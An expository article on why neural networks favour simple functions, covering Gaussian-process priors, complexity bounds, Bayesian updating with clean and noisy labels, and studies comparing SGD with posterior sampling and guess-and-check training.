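### Estimating the prior of a wide network

Counting is infeasible for 1,000 photographs, which have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible yes/no labellings, but there is an alternative for wide networks. A network computes a number before turning it into a yes or a no, and in a wide network this number is the sum of many small random contributions. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, which makes the network's random function a *Gaussian process*. The architecture and the variance of the initial weights determine how strongly the outputs on each pair of inputs correlate, and these correlations determine the prior.

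If a network's outputs on two inputs have correlation ρ, the probability that both inputs get the same label is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is ½ when ρ = 0 and 0.86 when ρ = 0.9. A network whose outputs are highly correlated for similar inputs is therefore more likely to give those inputs the same label.

There is no such simple formula for 1,000 inputs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a numerical approximation. They first tested it on ten handwritten digits, which have only 1,024 possible labellings. Ten million random networks with two layers of 784 neurons produced these labellings about as often as the Gaussian process did. The numerical approximation was less accurate and seemed to overestimate the probabilities. On 1,000 inputs, the team could only compare it with a second approximation, and the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by less than about 10%. If the logarithm is −500,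 a 10% difference changes the probability by a factor of about 10²¹, so the approximation is better suited to comparing very different probabilities than to finding any one of them precisely.

One such comparison helps show whether the prior suits real tasks. As the team replaced more of the true image labels with random ones, the estimated marginal likelihood P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, which means that random networks are far more likely to produce the true labels by chance than the randomized labels.

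### Why probable functions are simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound from a 2018 paper by Dingle, Camargo and Louis:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) approximates the *Kolmogorov complexity* of f, the length of the shortest computer program that prints f's outputs. No algorithm can compute this length exactly for every function. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

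The bound comes from an old idea in information theory. If all the functions are listed from most to least probable, a function with probability 1/1,000 must be among the first 1,000, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Ten bits are therefore enough to give its position in the list. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can reconstruct the list and look the function up. So the function's shortest description is no longer than about log₂(1/P(f)) bits plus a description of the network, which needs only a few numbers such as the depth and the width. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1 and b equal to the length of the network's description. With a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, a may take a different value.

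The bound implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. A uniform prior also satisfies it, so the bound doesn't imply that a network has any bias toward simple functions.

A simple function f can still have a low prior probability P(f), because its short description may have nothing to do with how networks compute. The parity function, "yes if the number of 1s is odd", takes one line to state. Mingard's thesis studies a small network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. With four binary inputs, 100 million random draws of the weights produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions, and parity functions came up far less often than other functions with equally long logical formulas. The gap widens as the number of inputs n grows. For parity on a fixed number of digits, log₂(1/P(f)) grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, while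 for functions with a fixed, small number of yes answers it grows no faster than (4/3)ⁿ.

Randomly drawn functions usually lie close to the bound, because functions far below it make up little of the total probability. At most 2^K functions have a shortest description of K bits, so the ones among them with a probability below 2^(−K)/1,000 together account for less than one draw in a thousand. This argument doesn't apply to a particular function chosen for some other reason, such as a behavior noticed in a trained agent. Such a behavior can be simple and still have a low prior probability, so showing that the prior favors it requires estimating that probability.

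### Simple by which measure?

"Simple" can mean many things, so a researcher might pick whichever measure of simplicity fits the data. Three measures are common for functions of binary inputs.

*Label entropy* depends only on the fraction p of inputs the function labels yes. It is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split.

*Lempel–Ziv complexity*, the main measure in the 2018 experiments, comes from file compression. It reads the 128 answers as a string and cuts the string into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log₂ 128 = 7. (Constant strings get a value of 7.)

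*Formula length* is the number of conditions in the shortest formula of the form "(this digit is 1 and that digit is 0) or (…) or …". Mingard's thesis uses this measure because the formula corresponds directly to the weights of the small discrete network.

Four functions of seven binary digits show how far the measures can disagree.

| Function | Label entropy | Lempel–Ziv complexity | Formula length |
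|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Yes only for 1111111 | 0.07 | 17.5 | 7 |
| Yes if the last digit is 1 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Yes if the number of 1s is odd | 1 | 91 | 448 |

Copying the last digit has the highest possible label entropy, although its formula has a single condition. Complexity measures disagree most strikingly on parity. Changing any digit changes the answer, so each yes input needs its own clause, and no function of seven digits needs a longer formula. A function chosen at random almost always has a shorter formula than parity but a higher Lempel–Ziv complexity.

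Label entropy alone can produce an enormous range of probabilities. In a Gaussian process where the outputs on every pair of the 128 inputs have correlation ½, we can write each output as a shared random number plus a private one, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. An input gets a yes when its private number exceeds minus the shared number. Minus the shared number is equally likely to have any rank among the 128 private numbers, so every count of yes answers from 0 to 128 is equally likely. "Always no" then has probability 1/129, while each function with 64 yes answers has probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. These probabilities differ by 37 orders of magnitude, even though this prior depends only on the number of yes answers. Such a range is therefore not evidence that networks are biased toward regular patterns.

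Better evidence comes from comparing functions with the same label entropy. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that among functions with the same number of yes answers, Lempel–Ziv complexity still appears to limit a function's probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained small networks on target functions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, and the networks still made more errors on targets with higher Lempel–Ziv complexity.

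Lempel–Ziv complexity also misses some regularities that the prior evidently favours. The 2018 networks could learn some functions with the maximum Lempel–Ziv complexity if another random network had generated them, but they did no better than guessing on truly random functions. The objection is therefore partly right, because no measure reliably predicts the probability of an individual function. Still, the preference for simple functions appears under several measures that weren't designed around neural networks.

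### Weight variance, depth and activation functions

The *activation function* is the rule that turns a neuron's total into its output. For networks whose activation function is ReLU, the scale of the initial weights hardly affects the prior. If the neurons add no constants to their totals, the scale has no effect, just as doubling a single neuron's weights left its answers unchanged.

With a different activation function, *tanh*, which squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1, the prior depends strongly on the scale of the initial weights. When these weights are small, the network is in the *ordered regime*, and similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. Large weights put it in the *chaotic regime*, where small differences between inputs grow until the outputs are almost unrelated. The correlations in the Gaussian process then shrink towards zero, and the prior becomes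 more uniform. According to Mingard, the prior of a chaotic tanh network becomes exactly uniform as the depth goes to infinity.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this change in tanh networks with ten layers of 40 neurons. They raised the standard deviation of the weights (in units that allow for the width of the layer) from 1 to 8 and drew 100 million random networks for each value. At 8, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Under Zipf's law, the most probable function would be about 10³⁶ times as probable as the average. The preference for simplicity at 8 is therefore weaker, and it does not offset the number of complex functions. Suppose, for illustration, that P(f) falls as 2^(−0.9K) rather than 2^(−K). Taken together, the functions with a complexity of 150 bits are then about 1,000 times as probable as those with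 50 bits, instead of equally probable. Networks trained from the chaotic regime also generalise worse on simple targets.

Adding layers can shift the prior towards simple functions or away from them, depending on the network. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' ReLU networks, going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because the smallest networks can't compute many of them. Increasing the depth to five and eight layers shifted the prior back towards simple functions. In a chaotic tanh network, extra layers bring the prior closer to uniform.

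Two architectures can also follow Zipf's law equally well and still favour different functions. Mingard found that fully connected, convolutional and residual networks ranked the labellings of the same images differently. Any claim that "the prior" favours some behavior therefore has to specify an architecture and an initialisation. (A pretrained network starts from yet another prior.)

### What the weights reveal about the function

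Bayesian statisticians usually place the prior on the weights, and critics have long complained that such priors are hard to interpret. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, examine what happens to them when a network has far more neurons than it needs. Their simplest example has one input x, M hidden neurons and the output

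f(x) = (w₁,₁w₂,₁ + w₁,₂w₂,₂ + … + w₁,ₘw₂,ₘ) x, with m = M.

This network can only compute a straight line through the origin, however many neurons it has, so only the slope in brackets matters. If each weight has mean zero and variance τ², the slope has variance Mτ⁴, where M is the number of neurons. Going from one neuron to 100 therefore makes the typical slope ten times as steep, unless the weights are made smaller to compensate. So changing the width changes the prior over functions, even if the prior on each weight stays the same.

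Suppose the data fix the slope at exactly 1. In a network with 100 neurons, each weight still has mean zero and a variance very close to τ², and the two weights of a neuron have a covariance of 1/100. Each weight's distribution, viewed separately, looks almost the same as its prior, although the data have completely determined the function. Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance *prior conformity*. They also found it in larger networks, using up to ten million posterior samples. It was clearest in the middle layers, though substantial correlations between weights remained even there.

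The change in the spread of individual weights during training is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has learned. The example also helps explain why Valle Pérez and colleagues use a prior over functions, rather than over weights, in their PAC-Bayes bound. The KL divergence between two distributions over weights is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions over functions they produce, and can be much larger.

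### Tasks on which simplicity hurts

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which ReLU networks are biased towards functions that are too simple. They optimised a separate activation function for each dataset. An inner loop trained a freshly initialised network with the current activation function, and an outer loop then adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured the complexity of the trained networks by adding up how much the output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

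On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned activation functions brought almost no improvement. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended very close to the GELU, a widely used smooth variant of the ReLU. But when the same networks had to output the class of an image as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions.

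The team also tested 16 tabular datasets, whose columns might contain dates or categories. In such data, a small change in one column can completely change the correct answer, and ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap, as did the much simpler change of replacing tanh(x) with tanh(αx) and tuning α. At initialisation, this is equivalent to multiplying all the weights and constants that feed into the neuron by α, so a larger α pushes a tanh network towards the chaotic regime. The same adjustment can therefore make a prior worse for simple targets but better for others. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some, the simple functions that ReLUs favour were already close to the best.

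These experiments measured trained networks rather than P(f), so they show that the activation function affects what a network learns but don't isolate the prior's role. Teney and colleagues attribute the effect to the architecture, based on earlier work with untrained networks. Their results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, suggest that complexity is only part of the explanation. On the number-prediction task, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

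## The update: how data reweight the prior

When the labels contain no noise, a training set changes the prior in only one way, by removing functions. With a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit and 0 for the rest, Bayes' rule only divides the survivors' probabilities by their total, P(S), so their ratios stay the same. For any two survivors f and g,

P(f|S) / P(g|S) = P(f) / P(g).

Suppose only two functions fit every training label, A with prior probability 0.15 and B with 0.03. Then P(S) = 0.18, and the posterior probabilities are 0.15/0.18 = 5/6 for A and 0.03/0.18 = 1/6 for B. A was five times as probable as B before training, and it still is. The other 82% of the prior belonged to functions that got at least one label wrong.

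More examples don't change these odds unless A and B give different outputs on at least one of them. If every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, a function that classifies by the animal and a function that classifies by the background both fit. A million more photographs of the same kind would leave their odds equal to the prior odds, but one photograph of a cow on a beach would eliminate the background function.

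Louis notes that the odds carry over exactly for a fixed training set, but not after averaging over training sets, because inaccurate functions fit fewer training sets. As in the single-draw argument above, a function with generalisation error ε fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If A has an error of 10% and B has an error of 1%, then A's average weight over training sets is 0.15 × 0.9^m and B's is 0.03 × 0.99^m. B's weight matches A's at about 17 examples, and at 50 it is 96% of their combined weight. So data can reverse the prior's ranking, but only by ruling out the function that the prior ranked higher.

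### Counting functions and weighing them

Suppose the data fit one simple function with prior probability 0.01 and 1,000 complex functions with prior probability 0.000001 each. The complex functions' probabilities add up to 0.001, so P(S) = 0.011 and the simple function holds 0.01/0.011, or about 91%, of the posterior. If all the functions were weighted equally, the complex ones would hold 99.9%. It would take 10,000 complex functions to match the simple one's probability, and 90,000 to reduce its share to 10%.

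*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) adds that when the target is simple, P(S) can be large enough for random guessing to fit the data after only a few tries. In the invented example, about one random network in 91 would fit all the labels without training. The paper also objects to treating volume, meaning the share of weight settings, as a basic explanation of generalisation. Whether a function generalises well depends on the target used to judge it, so "good functions take up more volume" is either ill-defined or a tautology. By contrast, researchers can measure a network's bias towards simple functions without knowing the target. In the example, the simple function's 91% share helps generalisation only if the target is also simple.

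### How strong the preference for simplicity must be

In real problems, complex functions outnumber simple ones by far more than a thousand to one, because the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity. Simple functions keep their share of the posterior only if the prior probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows.

A rough calculation shows how close the match has to be. Suppose there are 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits, up to a maximum K_max, and each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−αK). The target has complexity K_t and always fits. A function unrelated to the target matches m yes/no labels by luck with probability 2^(−m), so about 2^(K−m) functions of complexity K fit by luck. Their combined weight is 2^((1−α)K − m), compared with 2^(−αK_t) for the target. If α is below 1, the most complex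 functions have the largest combined weight, and the target outweighs them once

m > αK_t + (1 − α)K_max.

For functions of seven binary digits, K_max is about 128, which gives the following numbers of labels.

| α | Target of 30 bits | Target of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 114 |
| 0 (uniform prior) | 128 | 128 |

(Adding up all levels of complexity, instead of taking only the heaviest, raises these thresholds by at most about seven labels.)

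With α = 1, the learner needs about as many labels as the target's description has bits. With a uniform prior it needs all 128 labels, so it can only memorise. Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 adds only ten labels for the simple target, but the increase grows with the number of possible inputs. With 10,000 inputs instead of 128, K_max would be about 10,000, and learning the same 30-bit target would take about 1,027 labels instead of 30. Mingard and colleagues show more generally in their Occam's razor study that a prior with α slightly below 1 is much less able to counteract the growth in the number of functions.

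The calculation leaves out functions that agree with the target on most inputs, which fit the training data far more often than by chance. These functions also generalise well, so leaving them out does little harm. Beyond the thresholds, functions that fit by chance no longer matter, and this can happen well before the learner identifies the exact target.

### Changing the prior and keeping the data

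A good test of this account is to change a network's prior while keeping the data fixed. Mingard and colleagues did this with the ten-layer tanh networks described above. They compared an ordered network, whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, with a chaotic network, whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8. The chaotic network's prior puts much more probability on complex functions.

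The two networks learned functions of seven binary digits from 64 labels. The function that the ordered network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the chaotic network typically learned functions more complex than the target.

In another experiment, the team gave the learners 100 of the 128 labels, which leaves 2²⁸ (about 270 million) functions that fit. They set a ceiling on Lempel–Ziv complexity and discarded every function above it. The error of a learner that picks at random among the remaining functions grew steadily as the ceiling rose beyond the target's complexity. The ordered network's error hardly changed, because that network rarely learned very complex functions anyway. In 10,000 samples, the ordered network produced no solution with a complexity above about 70, and the chaotic network produced none below about 70.

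### Predicting what the networks learn

The team also tried to use Bayes' rule to predict the complexity of the learned functions. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, too many to sum the posterior over individually, so they grouped the functions by complexity.

They estimated the prior P(K), the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K, from 100 million random networks. For the likelihood, they went through every function that differs from the target on at most five inputs (about 276 million) and sampled others further away. At each level of complexity, they averaged (1 − ε)^m over the five functions with the lowest error. They then multiplied this average by P(K) and normalized the result to get the predicted posterior.

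The likelihood falls quickly with distance from the target. With m = 64 examples, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.08 for a function that is wrong on five of the 128 inputs, and about 10⁻⁸ for one that is wrong on a quarter of them. Functions close to the target usually have a similar complexity, so the likelihood peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak sharpens as m grows. Because this curve depends only on the data, any difference between the predictions for the ordered and chaotic networks must come from the prior.

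For comparison, the team trained 1,000 networks of each kind, each with fresh initial weights and its own training set. The main comparisons used three targets, with Lempel–Ziv complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5. In both regimes, the predicted distributions followed the main trends in the trained networks as the target and the number of examples varied. Averaging over one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference.

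The prediction relies on a questionable shortcut, though. It multiplies the prior probability of *all* functions at a given complexity by the average likelihood of the best five. Suppose a level contains 1,000 equally probable functions, one nearly right and the rest wrong on half the inputs. The nearly right function makes up a fifth of the best five but only a thousandth of the level, so the formula overstates the level's weight about 200 times. An equal overstatement at every level would cancel in the rescaling, but there is no reason to expect that, because higher levels contain many more functions. Mingard and colleagues call the step an ansatz and justify it by its success.

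(A smaller inaccuracy comes from treating the examples as independent draws, when the training set never repeats an input. With 64 of the 128 inputs in the training set, a function with one wrong answer survives with probability ½, while the formula gives 0.61. With five wrong answers, the figures are 0.03 and 0.08.)

A second comparison avoids the shortcut. For networks trained on squared error, the Gaussian process gives the Bayesian posterior almost directly. The team approximated this posterior with a network 16,384 neurons wide, training only its last layer. Its distribution over function complexity closely matched that of ordinary trained networks with ten layers of 64 neurons. This is good evidence that the posterior predicts how complex the learned functions will be. But very different functions can have the same complexity, so the match does not establish whether training finds each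 function at the rate the posterior implies.

### Is the prior the only thing that changed?

Larger initial weights change the prior of a tanh network, but they could also affect training in other ways. ReLU networks provide a partial check, because the scale of their weights hardly affects their prior. When they were trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the scale hardly affected generalisation either, as the account predicts.

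With squared error, however, ReLU networks with larger initial weights generalised worse even though their prior had barely changed. The team attributes this to margins, the distances between the network's outputs and the boundary between yes and no. Squared error is lowest when the outputs are exactly +1 or −1, so their initial scale matters in a way it does not for cross-entropy. The scale of the weights can therefore affect generalisation without changing the prior over functions, which may explain some of the chaotic network's poor performance.

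The results on images are more limited. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger weights and extra layers made the prior more complex and generalisation worse, as in the seven-digit experiments. But they could not calculate the likelihood for such large problems, so they rely on the resemblance to the seven-digit results. They also claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, and treat the improvements engineers get from tuning a working network as a separate question.

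### Mistakes and noisy labels

Under exact fitting, a single wrong training label gives the true function zero posterior probability. If a labeller mislabels 5% of inputs, the true function fits all of 64 training labels with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the posterior keeps only functions that reproduce the labeller's mistakes.

A likelihood that allows for mistakes solves this problem. Suppose each yes/no label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A function that disagrees with k of the m labels then has the likelihood

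P(S|f) = η^k (1 − η)^(m−k).

Each disagreement multiplies the function's weight by η/(1 − η), which is 1/19 for η = 5%. The result is the Gibbs posterior with β = ln[(1 − η)/η], here about 2.9. The surviving functions no longer keep their prior odds, because a high enough prior can now offset a wrong answer.

In the example with one simple function and 1,000 complex ones, suppose the complex functions fit every label and the simple one misses one. Requiring an exact fit would eliminate the simple function. With η = 5%, its weight falls from 0.01 to about 0.0005, compared with 0.001 for the complex functions combined, so it has 34% of the posterior. With η = 20%, a miss only divides the weight by four, and the simple function has 71%.

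A network that fits noisy labels exactly has to learn the exceptions as well as the rule, and exceptions take many bits to describe. Identifying which 250 of 1,000 yes/no labels were flipped takes about 806 bits. The target can therefore be very complex even when the underlying rule is simple. Mingard and colleagues made MNIST harder in this way by randomising 25% or 50% of the labels on 1,000 training images and training networks to fit them all. As the corruption increased, the networks with a stronger simplicity bias lost some of their advantage over the others.

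Even without noise, the 0–1 likelihood only approximates what training optimizes. Networks usually reach a very low loss as well as zero training errors, and the loss depends on the raw outputs. If the correct output is 1 and any positive output counts as yes, 0.9 and 0.1 are both classified correctly, but the squared error is 81 times as large for 0.1. Two functions with the same prior probability can therefore get different weights if one of them comes mostly from parameter settings whose outputs are close to the decision boundary.

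### When the target is complex

A bias towards simplicity improves predictions on simple targets and worsens them on others. As in the three-input example, half of the functions that fit the training labels output yes on any new input and half output no. Averaged over all possible targets, every learner is therefore wrong half the time on new inputs, whatever its prior. This is one of the *no free lunch* theorems. A network that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others, but there are so many complex functions that its average shortfall on each can be tiny.

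Mingard and colleagues trained the ordered network on 16 of the 32 inputs to the five-digit binary parity function, and it did worse than random guessing on the rest. It also had trouble with "yes if the last two digits are equal", a function that is easy to describe but never turned up in 100 million random networks. A target is hard for a network when its prior probability is low, and a long description is the most common cause of this but not the only one. More data can make up for a low prior. With seven digits and 100 of the 128 labels, the network generalised well on both kinds of function.

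So the update cannot justify the prior it starts from. The philosophical paper *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses the Occam's razor study in this light. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives short computer programs a higher prior probability than long ones and then eliminates programs that contradict the data. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, so the method is less universal than it looks. The paper argues that a neural network's prior is, strictly speaking, unjustified too, and that researchers should therefore try to understand its assumptions about the data.

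Those assumptions can fail on practical tasks. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks were too biased towards simplicity in *shortcut learning*, where a network relies on an easy cue such as the grass behind the cow, as well as in the tabular and number-prediction tasks described above. Learned activation functions that favoured more complex functions did better. If the cue and the intended rule agree on every training example, the odds between them depend on the prior, and collecting more of the same examples cannot change those odds.

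## Whether gradient descent samples from the posterior

A function's posterior probability depends only on the prior and the data, but the function that gradient descent reaches also depends on the slope of the loss along the path from its starting weights. Gradient descent can therefore reach a function more or less often than the function's posterior probability implies.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at a random value between 0 and 10. Weights from 2 to 2.1 compute function A, weights from 7 to 7.9 compute function B, and both functions fit the data. Everywhere else, the loss is the distance to the nearer range. B's range is nine times as long as A's, so the posterior probability of B is 90%. But under gradient descent, every run that starts below 4.55 ends at A, so only 54.5% of runs end at B.

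In some models, gradient descent from random starting weights samples exactly from the posterior. This happens in the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ when it has a single training example, with input (1, 1) and label 1, and both starting weights are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared error has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts until they sum to 1, which preserves their difference. Bayes' rule also fixes the sum at 1, and it leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged because the sum and difference of two such weights are independent. Both methods therefore produce the same distribution of weights, and on the new input (1, 0) both give outputs with mean ½ and variance ½. According to Mingard and colleagues, Matthews and co-authors proved a general version of this result for linear regression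 in 2017.

Gradient descent no longer matches the posterior, though, if w₁ starts with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The mean output on (1, 0) is still ½ under gradient descent, but it rises to 0.8 under the posterior, which puts most of the required change on the weight with the wider prior.

### Why training might find large volumes first

In a neural network, the volumes of different functions differ by far more than nine to one. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) bases its case for agreement between gradient descent and the posterior on these large differences. If one function has 10²⁰ times the volume of another, the slopes would have to favour the smaller region by a similar factor to cancel the difference. The paper therefore argues that the size of a function's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting weights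 from which training reaches it, should be roughly proportional to the function's volume, with smaller deviations that depend on the details of the search.

Biologists call a similar effect the "arrival of the frequent". Many gene sequences fold into the same RNA structure, and some structures have far more sequences than others. Evolution tends to reach the structures with many sequences first, and the structures found in nature are largely the ones that random sampling of sequences would produce. Mingard and colleagues think this is a better analogy for training than the usual one from physics. Gradient descent with the right kind of random noise eventually converges to the posterior, but this can take prohibitively long, and the noise in SGD is different. The evolutionary argument doesn't require convergence, so it suits networks whose training stops as soon as they fit the data.

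Both versions of the argument are heuristic. The weight settings that fit the training set make up only a fraction P(S) of the prior, so almost no training run starts in the region where it ends. A function's basin of attraction therefore lies almost entirely outside the function's own region, and the volume of that region doesn't determine how far the basin extends. The argument is also weakest for functions with similar volumes, because a hundredfold advantage from the slopes can easily reverse odds of three to one, though it can't offset a factor of 10²⁰.

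A rival explanation is that SGD tends to find *flat* minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. One problem is that in a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the function unchanged but can change how flat the loss looks. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, log P(f) predicted a trained network's test error more reliably than flatness did, including with several variants of SGD. This supports the importance of volume for generalisation, but it doesn't measure how often training finds each function.

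### Counting functions on both sides

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* reports such a measurement. Mingard and colleagues estimated the optimiser's distribution as described in the background, discarding runs that failed to fit the training set. To estimate the posterior, they replaced the network with its infinite-width Gaussian process. For squared error, this process's posterior outputs on the test inputs have a known formula, so they could draw samples, turn each output into a yes or a no, and count functions as they had for the trained networks. Cross-entropy has no such formula, so they used a further approximation to estimate P(f) and P(S), then divided P(f) by P(S).

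They used four yes/no tasks.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digit (MNIST) | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 10,000 | 100 |
| Type of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | The same, and several convolutional networks | 10,000 | 100 |
| Positive or negative film review (IMDb) | LSTM, which reads text one word at a time | 45,000 | 50 |
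| Radar signals from the ionosphere | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 neurons | 301 | 50 |

The MNIST experiment used squared error and drew a million samples each from the optimiser's distribution and the posterior. Out of about 10³⁰ possible functions, the same few tens made up 90% of the probability in both distributions. Each one's probabilities under the two distributions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the optimiser's distribution and 99.96% of the posterior. On average, the trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images and the posterior samples misclassified 1.61%.

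The probabilities also correlated on the other three tasks, though less tightly in the experiments that needed the extra approximation. On the clothing task, the team changed the architecture by adding max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image. This raised the probability of the most accurate function they found, both under the posterior and among trained networks.

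The agreement on 913 functions amounts to agreement on at most 100 error rates, one for each image, most of them close to zero. With about two mistakes per hundred images, the common functions differ only in which few images they get wrong. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is close to a product of these error rates. Two methods that misread the same ambiguous digits at similar rates would therefore agree on hundreds of functions.

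Similar accuracy alone doesn't produce this agreement. The team ran the same comparison with the *neural tangent kernel*, an idealised mathematical model of gradient descent with infinitely small steps on infinitely wide networks, and found that it predicted the results of training less well than the posterior did. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the posterior and SGD, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the optimiser's distribution, compared with 97.7% for the functions found by posterior sampling.

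The method has two main limits. The posterior always comes from a Gaussian process rather than the network itself, and the test sets are tiny. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed, which made it infeasible to count functions on a thousand images.

### Batch size, optimiser and wrong labels

In practice, the optimiser and its settings affect the result of training. They would not if training sampled from the posterior, because neither changes the prior or the data. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network on cross-entropy with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

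| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

The posterior is the same in every row, but the error in the third is more than twice that in the first. Raising the learning rate offset much of the effect of the larger batches, and the most common functions then had almost the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With squared error, by contrast, larger batches generalised better.

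The choice of optimiser had a similar effect. Adam and Adagrad produced nearly the same distribution over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. All four distributions still correlated well with the posterior. The correlation also held when training with Adagrad continued for 64 passes after the network had fitted the data.

Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order effects, and they are small compared with the enormous range of probabilities among the functions that fit the training data. But a doubled error rate is easy to notice in practice, and the frequency of some other learned behavior could change by as much.

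Wrong labels caused a much larger gap. When the team randomised 20% of the training labels and trained the network to fit them all, the average test error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the optimiser's distribution. Training still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but it usually ended in functions that never appeared among the posterior samples.

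The volume argument predicts this failure. Fitting random labels requires a complex function, and no small group of complex functions dominates the posterior, so differences in volume no longer outweigh other factors. Conversely, agreement improved as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 20,000 and the posterior became more concentrated.

### Removing gradient descent

With a very small training set, researchers can sample from the posterior directly, without a Gaussian process, by drawing random weights until a network fits every example. Chiang, Ni and colleagues call this *guess and check* in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). But the number of guesses grows quickly with the size of the training set. If a random network has an independent ½ chance of getting each yes/no label right, fitting 16 labels takes about 65,000 guesses on average, and fitting 32 takes about four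 billion.

Chiang and colleagues trained a version of LeNet, an early image network, with more than 10,000 weights on between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Such a network can fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Even so, the guessed networks reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. To explain this, the team proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that functions that generalise well take up more of weight space than functions that do not, so training needs no bias of its own.

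The similarity held only among networks with similar losses. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already fits its data lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any of the network's answers. The team therefore normalised the weights, sorted the networks by the resulting loss and compared those in the same range. In slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that without this sorting SGD does much better than guessing, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

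Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn SGD's starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Such weights make the network's outputs large, so its loss is already tiny once it classifies every example correctly. The gradients then almost vanish and training effectively stops, often with a decision boundary very close to some training images.

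Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the large starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check didn't improve, because scaling the weights doesn't change a ReLU network's classifications. SGD with standard starting weights therefore made less than a quarter as many mistakes as a typical draw from the posterior.

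They also used guess and check to find networks that fitted all 16 images, then trained those networks further with SGD. This improved test accuracy in almost all cases. The result is hard to reconcile with posterior sampling, because a method that samples from a distribution should leave that distribution unchanged when its starting points are drawn from it.

Peleg and Hein's results suggest that SGD's higher accuracy is not fully explained by sampling from a different posterior, one that rewards low loss as well as correct answers. After a single pass through the data, SGD networks had losses similar to those of guessed networks, but they were still more accurate than guessed networks with the same normalised loss.

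These results don't directly contradict the MNIST agreement reported by Mingard and colleagues, because the conditions were so different. Sixteen examples rule out much less of the prior than 10,000 do, which leaves SGD many more kinds of function to choose among. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian-process approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. But guess and check can't settle what happens with 10,000 examples either, because sampling random networks until one fits them all would take far too long.

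### What the architecture contributes

The architecture still contributes something, despite the gap in accuracy. Guess and check was right 82.8% of the time on zeros and sevens, while a guesser with no preference among functions would be right half the time. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result of Chiang and colleagues also holds when squared error replaces cross-entropy, but disappears when an "unbiased learner" replaces the ordinary network. So how the weights encode functions matters more here than the choice of loss.

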